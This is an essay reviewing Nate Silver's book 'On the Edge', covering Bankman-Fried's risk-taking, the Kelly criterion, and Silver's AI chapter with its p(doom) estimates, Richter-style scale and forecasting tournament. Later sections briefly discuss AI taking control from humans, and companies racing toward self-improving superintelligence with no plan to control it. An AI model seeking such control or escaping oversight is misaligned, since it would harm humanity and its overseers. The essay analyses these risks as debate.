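Bankman-Fried told Silver that people who never miss a flight spend too much time in airports. Silver used to think about air travel this way, but the remark worried him because missing a flight is usually tolerable, and Bankman-Fried was using the same reasoning to justify much larger risks.

The largest gamble was a thought experiment that Cowen, on his podcast, had put to Bankman-Fried. The Cato Institute's reviewer remembers it as a 51 percent chance of doubling the number of Earths and a 49 percent chance of ending all life. Silver describes it as an even chance of making the world slightly more than twice as good or blowing it up. The expected value is positive in either version, and Bankman-Fried agreed to play repeatedly.

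Suppose that each win multiplies the value of the world by 2.02 and each loss destroys everything. Starting from a value of 1:

- Expected value after one toss: 0.5 × 2.02 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.01
- Expected value after ten tosses: 1.01^10 ≈ 1.10
- Chance of surviving ten tosses: 0.5^10 = 1 in 1,024
- Value of the world if it survives: 2.02^10 ≈ 1,131

Ten tosses therefore raise the expected value by about 10 percent and almost certainly end the world. The average rises only because the one outcome in 1,024 where the world survives is so good. Gamblers call the chance of losing everything the risk of ruin, and here it gets closer to certainty with every toss.

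The Kelly criterion, the rule for sizing bets that Gelman brought up, avoids this. It gives the stake at which a bettor's money grows fastest over a long series of bets. A winning toss on these terms pays a profit of $1.02 per dollar staked, so the right stake is 0.5 − 0.5 ÷ 1.02, or about 1 percent of the bettor's money. The advantage is so small that the money would typically take about 14,000 tosses to double at that stake. A bettor who stakes more than about twice the Kelly amount will probably get poorer over time, even though each bet has a positive expected value. Silver mentions the rule only near the end of the book and jokes that readers should have bet on it appearing sooner.

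Nobody can stake 1 percent of the world, so someone who followed Kelly would have to refuse the toss. Bankman-Fried could correctly reply that refusing gives up expected value. The Kelly rule suits a person who wants to keep playing, but it is not an argument against caring only about the average over all possible worlds. Silver does not accept that goal. He told 80,000 Hours that it is rational to maximize expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low. His example was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which might have been a bad investment but was very unlikely to bankrupt Musk.

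Bankman-Fried's reasoning is weaker still when the stake is money. He claimed that a second $100 billion was worth as much to him as the first because he planned to give it away. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, pointed out that a donor with $10 billion would already struggle to find more to fund in the fairly small causes Bankman-Fried cared about. So even an unselfish donor had good reason not to risk a fortune to double it.

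### Why he took such risks

Silver thinks Bankman-Fried was bad at judging risk, the skill he was famous for. He told Confino that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" as well as willing to gamble everything, and that he could not recognize that Bitcoin might fall. His best evidence is Bankman-Fried's answer to a question four or five months before the trial. Silver asked whether he would accept a plea deal with a two-year sentence, and Bankman-Fried said he would have to think about it. Assuming a conviction meant 25 years, turning down the deal would shorten his expected time in prison only if his chance of acquittal was above 92 percent. Bankman-Fried then testified at the trial, which Silver thinks probably added ten or fifteen years to his sentence.

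Wiblin had assumed that Bankman-Fried's coin toss was an exaggerated way of recommending a bit more risk, since people with a background in philosophy often say such things. Silver answered that Bankman-Fried had been consistent about it in all their conversations. Repeated interviews have the advantage of revealing such consistency, but someone can repeat a claim for years without meaning it. Bankman-Fried's use of customers' deposits is better evidence that he would risk ruin.

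Wiblin also suggested that success had damaged Bankman-Fried's judgment. Silver found this plausible and compared it to "winners' tilt", in which a poker player on a lucky run starts to play emotionally and badly. Silver also wondered whether Bankman-Fried was self-destructive. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda and later quit, told Silver that Bankman-Fried had confided in her that prison didn't seem so bad, because he felt little pleasure anyway.

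Wiblin's most serious alternative was that Bankman-Fried had the wrong values. A decent person would have counted taking customers' money as a very serious harm, whatever the odds of paying it back. This explains the fraud better than Silver's diagnosis does. Misjudging Bitcoin explains why someone would lose his own money, but not why he would lose other people's and lie about it. Silver's diagnosis does not explain the coin toss either, because Cowen had supplied the odds, so Bankman-Fried could not have misjudged them. Bankman-Fried seems to have been wrong about the odds, how much to bet and whose money he could use, and better arithmetic would have fixed only some of these errors.

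### How far to trust the interviews

Mowshowitz noticed no mistakes in the gambling chapters, which cover subjects he knows well. He calls this the reverse of "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing a newspaper's errors on one's own subject and then trusting it on everything else. He is less happy with the chapters on Silicon Valley, where he thinks Silver accepts too much of the story insiders tell outsiders and assumes that investors and founders have more of a good gambler's virtues than they do. He has a similar complaint about the book's history of OpenAI.

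Silver has played poker for twenty years and can tell when a poker player is talking nonsense, and gambling leaves records of who won and how much. A venture capitalist's account of how he spotted a great founder is much harder to check. Silver did get private data from Andreessen Horowitz, but the firm had an incentive to share figures that made it look good.

But Silver also worries, according to Rosen in the Washington Examiner, that Silicon Valley is more prone to groupthink than people believe and that venture capital is coming to resemble the institutions it meant to disrupt. Silver told Hickey that his portrait of Thiel isn't particularly flattering, and that some reviewers missed this because he doesn't call Thiel a bad person after every sentence.

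Silver's choice of people is a bigger problem than his trust in them. Dave Karpf, who reviewed the book for Foreign Policy, objects that it celebrates the winners of a gambling economy and lacks any concept of systemic risk, the danger that many bets fail together and bring down people who never made them. Silver told Hickey that with Bankman-Fried in the book, he didn't need a down-on-his-luck sports bettor. But a billionaire who committed fraud is a poor example of what happens to ordinary gamblers who lose, most of whom broke no laws and just ran out of money.

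Silver advises people to take more risks with their money and careers. He says that for every poker player who is too aggressive, ten are not aggressive enough. John Coates, a former trader who studies the biology of risk, told him that many funds cannot get their good traders to use their full risk allowance. Silver also cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which people let a coin toss decide whether to leave a job or a relationship, and those who made a change were happier on average.

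Mowshowitz points to the word "good" in Coates's remark. Funds would be glad to see their bad traders take less risk, and overbetting usually costs more than underbetting. He also notes that studies like Levitt's follow people only over the medium term, so they can miss the rewards of persisting for many years. Levitt's study is still the best evidence of the three because he asked people before they knew how their decisions would turn out.

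The coin toss shows that starting with the winners can be misleading. If 1,024 founders each bet everything on each of ten tosses at Bankman-Fried's odds, on average one would end up with 1,131 times his original money and the other 1,023 would have nothing. The survivor would be rich, confident and worth interviewing. He might truthfully describe his courage and careful preparation, and Silver could question him five or six times without finding out that the bets were terrible. To find that out, Silver would need a list of all the founders from before the first toss.

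## The AI chapter: forecasts, expert disagreement and Silver's conclusion

Silver thinks the people building advanced AI may be making a real bet like the one in Bankman-Fried's coin-toss thought experiment. He treats it as the River's largest bet, which is why the book, which opens at a poker tournament, builds up to Chapter ∞, on AI. Most of the people who would suffer if the bet went wrong have no say in whether anyone makes it.

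Silver could simulate a poker professional's year because tournaments publish their payouts. He has no comparable data for a simulation of AI, because nobody has ever built a machine smarter than people. He has to rely on the opinions of people who have thought about the subject, and they disagree enormously.

### Whom Silver asked

Mowshowitz calls Silver's sources for the chapter excellent and lists six. Two of them, Sam Altman and the pseudonymous Roon, work at OpenAI. The other four have spent years worrying about AI. Ajeya Cotra is known for a long report that forecasts AI progress from estimates of the computing power it will need. Scott Alexander is the rationalists' best-known blogger, and Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, their main forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start the rationalist community, expects AI that is smarter than people to kill everyone. None of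 the six is known mainly for thinking AI overrated, a view many experts hold.

Silver asks about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Bayesian Investor, Silver listened fairly carefully to Yudkowsky and decided Yudkowsky was too much of a hedgehog, a forecaster who explains everything with one big idea. Silver prefers to consider a range of models and be less certain about all of them, and he takes Cotra's views as an example.

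A wide range is appropriate for p(doom) because nobody has much practice at estimating the chance of the end of the world. Elsewhere in the book, Silver describes a hand in which the poker player Tom Dwan could profitably call a bet only if his opponent was bluffing at least 25 percent of the time. Silver suggests that small physical cues may have moved Dwan's estimate from 20 percent to 29. Dwan could make such fine distinctions because he had played a great many hands. But a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Someone who puts p(doom) between 2 and 20 percent can conclude that precautions are worth taking without narrowing the estimate.

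Silver also criticizes the Village for ignoring what he calls the scientific consensus on AI risk. Bayesian Investor thinks "consensus" may be too strong, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue and even about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Bayesian Investor also says that experts have never reacted to an invention in quite this way before, which is probably the more defensible version of Silver's point.

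### The Technological Richter Scale

About four-fifths of the way through the book, Silver introduces a scale for ranking inventions by how much they change the world. He borrows two features from the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each step up means ten times the impact, and inventions become about ten times rarer with each step. (He describes a magnitude 7 earthquake as ten times more powerful than a 6. The shaking is ten times larger, but the energy released is about 32 times greater.) Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes the levels in full. In summary they are:

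| Level | What the invention achieves | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remains a half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | Works, but never spreads | A family's way of brining chicken |
| 3 | Enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | Finds a buyer | Any invention that sells |
| 5 | Matters within its product category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Disrupts its field; a contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
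| 7 | Changes daily life; among the leading inventions of a decade | Credit cards (low 7s), social media (high 7s) |
| 8 | Disrupts all of society; a candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Alters the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Silver also gives nuclear weapons a 9, though he admits they are an odd case. They hardly affect daily life in a country under a superpower's protection, but he is thinking in expected values, and they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

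The scale has no unit, so the placements are matters of judgment. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz objected and would give the blockchain a low 6 at best. He polled his followers, who overwhelmingly ranked it below various inventions in the 6s. The scale is logarithmic, so rating an invention one level too high overstates its importance tenfold.

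The scale is more useful for AI, where people disagree by more than one level. Bayesian Investor reports that skeptics expect AI to reach at most an 8 this century, while worriers expect something like a 10, which would have a hundred times the impact of an 8. He says almost nobody expects it to end up between 8.5 and 9.5 over the next few decades, so averaging the two camps' forecasts would give a 9, which neither camp expects.

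Silver pairs the scale with a chart of how good or bad the outcome might be at each level. At 10, he thinks the result would be either very good or very bad, with the odds about even. Suppose a skeptic and a worrier both accept those odds but differ on how likely AI is to reach level 10 (the 2 and 80 percent here are invented for illustration):

- Skeptic's p(doom): 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent
- Worrier's p(doom): 0.80 × 0.5 = 40 percent

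Their estimates differ by a factor of forty, even though they agree completely about what such a powerful AI would do. Mowshowitz thinks many disputes about AI risk, perhaps most, are like this. People who say everything will be fine are mostly arguing that AI will never reach a 10. He wishes they would say so, because then the two sides could argue about capabilities.

The rarity rule gives skeptics a decent argument. If an 8 comes about once a century, a 10 should come about once in ten thousand years, so the chance of one in any given century is around 1 percent. That fits Silver's example of an epoch, the Holocene, the roughly twelve thousand years in which humans have been the dominant species. The worriers answer that past inventions are a poor guide to one that could itself invent things. Mowshowitz also takes seriously the idea that AI progress follows an S-curve, fast in the middle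 and slow at the end, and that the slow part might be near. In 2024 he described the skeptics' scenario as one in which AI stopped improving at about the level of GPT-5, and even then he expected it to matter at least as much as the internet. Models have since gone well past that level.

People who use the scale can still disagree about the odds. Mowshowitz accepts that a 10 would be very good or very bad, but he thinks very bad is more likely. He expects people and companies that hand more decisions to capable AIs to outcompete those that don't, until humans control very little. He thinks this could happen even if engineers learn to make each AI do what its owner wants. If AI stops at 8, he would put the chance of an extremely good outcome above 70 percent, which is more optimistic than Silver's chart.

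### The persuasion tournament

Silver bases his account of what careful forecasters believe on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, helped organize the tournament.

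*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after another round of debate everyone forecast again. The organizers paid participants for persuasion as well as accuracy, so they had a reason to share their best arguments.

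The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for 2100, from all causes together:

| | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| Superforecasters | 9 percent | 1 percent |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even the lower figure is alarming in expected-value terms, because a 0.38 percent chance of eight billion people dying amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

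Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They reported this in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of their study. The disagreement was also hard to test, because the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators even though they differed about extinction.

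Silver writes that the participants who disagreed about AI "really didn't get along". Peter McCluskey (Bayesian Investor), who took part in the tournament, thinks this is wrong, though he can't tell whether the mistake was Silver's or Tetlock's. He got along pretty well with the people he disagreed with. They all seemed sane and fairly competent to him, and they differed over a few very important factual claims, but he was frustrated by where they directed their attention. He expects AI to pass 9.5 on Silver's scale in a decade or so, but his reasons are many small observations from using AI systems, which are hard to turn into an argument that would persuade a skeptic.

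McCluskey was one of 169 participants, and other teams may have had different experiences. A commenter on the institute's announcement wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Other participants complained that they were writing to anonymous usernames in comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. Their complaints suggest that the two sides failed to converge at least partly because of the format, and that they might have moved closer if they had talked on the phone.

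The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and effective altruists tend to worry about AI. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' 6 percent estimate may therefore reflect who was willing to spend four months debating extinction as well as what they knew.

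Both groups' estimates may also depend on how the organizers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in ten thousand, than when asked for percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably right, but even a much smaller effect could matter for an estimate of 0.38 percent.

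The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Readers who trusted the superforecasters' lower estimate because of their better record now have less reason to. But accuracy over three years, averaged across many subjects, is weak evidence about extinction by 2100. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT's release, so they were already old when Silver's book came out.

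### Silver's conclusion and its critics

Silver concludes that the risk of catastrophe is real and important if AI keeps advancing, but that simply stopping would be too harmful. He spends much of the chapter on the danger of technological stagnation. Declining to build AI is also a bet, because it gives up whatever discoveries and growth the technology would have brought.

The Cato Institute's reviewer finds Silver's conclusions on AI and most other issues sensible and generally middle-of-the-road. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried, calls Silver's view on AI "incomplete but eminently reasonable" but criticizes how he reaches it. He found the discussion of the arguments for existential risk extremely abrupt, unlike anything else in the book, and shorter than the case against stagnation. He also thinks Silver's history of OpenAI essentially repeats Altman's own account.

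The best defense of the chapter is that Silver was writing for newcomers near the end of a very long book, and that explaining AI risk properly takes a lot of background. Mowshowitz accepts most of this. He found no technical errors, considers the chapter a real attempt by an outsider to understand the subject, and can see how Silver reached his conclusion. But this defense excuses the short treatment of the risk arguments better than it excuses the OpenAI history, because Altman was an interested party and Silver had shown with Bankman-Fried that he could check a founder's story against other evidence.

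A harder problem is that the conclusion fits poorly with the rest of the book. Silver's own rule is to keep the risk of ruin very low. A society that builds AI too slowly loses years of progress but can still change its mind, which it couldn't do after extinction. If a level-10 AI has about an even chance of ending very badly, a good poker player would want to avoid that bet or make it smaller. Silver could reply that no single company or country can decide this, because if one stops, the others will continue. That is a serious reply, but it supports trying to get everyone to slow down together as much as it supports going ahead.

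### What Silver has said since

In July 2024, before the book was published, Silver told Conversations with Tyler that he had become less convinced that superintelligence was inevitable in the six months since he sent the book to the printer. He thought AI might plateau at the level of a very smart human generalist. He also suggested that language models might reveal more about the mathematical structure of language than about intelligence.

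Tyler Cowen asked Silver when an AI would be as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. Cowen guessed three or four years, possibly two. Silver said 15 or 20. He argued that prediction is a hard skill that benefits from life experience, and that loosely structured problems are difficult for both AIs and people. Election forecasting, his specialty, has very little data and requires a lot of judgment.

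A year later, in July 2025, Cowen returned to the question on Conversations with Tyler, though he remembered Silver's answer as "at least 10 to 15 years". Silver didn't correct him and said that was probably about right. He added that AI had made slightly less progress than he expected, at about the 40th percentile. Cowen pointed out that AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and shortened his own forecast to one or two years.

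Silver replied that the world keeps changing, unlike a mathematics problem, and that companies had been teaching to the test. His best example was poker, which language models still played very badly. A poker player has to work out how a particular opponent is playing and adapt within seconds. He also doubted that an AI could learn a superforecaster's judgment by imitation. He compared it to learning about art from his partner, an artist, which might get him to a B+, and said that a B+ trader often loses in a market. Cowen found superforecasters less remarkable, saying they were disciplined and had good methods but weren't Einsteins.

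Cowen's timeline of one to two years ends by July 2027, while Silver's forecast extends well into the 2030s. They disagreed about how capable AI will become, which is the important question according to the scale. Silver had never assumed that AI would stay harmless, but his slower timetable made the risk look more distant.

Silver's tone changed in 2026. Early in the year he published a newsletter article called *The singularity won't be gentle*, apparently an answer to Altman's optimistic essay *The Gentle Singularity*. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, he introduced a conversation with the writer Jasmine Sun by remarking on how out of touch Silicon Valley had become with the rest of the country's concerns. Both pieces are hard to reconcile with the view that he takes Altman's word for things.

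In November he went further, in an article titled *AI is moving way too fast*. In a passage that Silver (2026) also posted as a note, he called the situation "increasingly unhinged". He wrote that it seemed "insane" for OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to be racing toward recursive superintelligence (AI that keeps building better versions of itself) with no confident plan to control it, let alone align it with broader human interests.

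Silver still holds the chapter's central claim, that the danger is real if AI keeps advancing. He has dropped his doubts of 2024 and 2025 at least enough to treat superintelligence as something the companies might build. His worry about the pace of progress has changed more. In the book he warned at length about what the world would lose if AI progress stalled, but by November 2026 he was complaining that it was going too fast. He could consistently hold both views, because objecting to a race is different from wanting nobody to build the technology.
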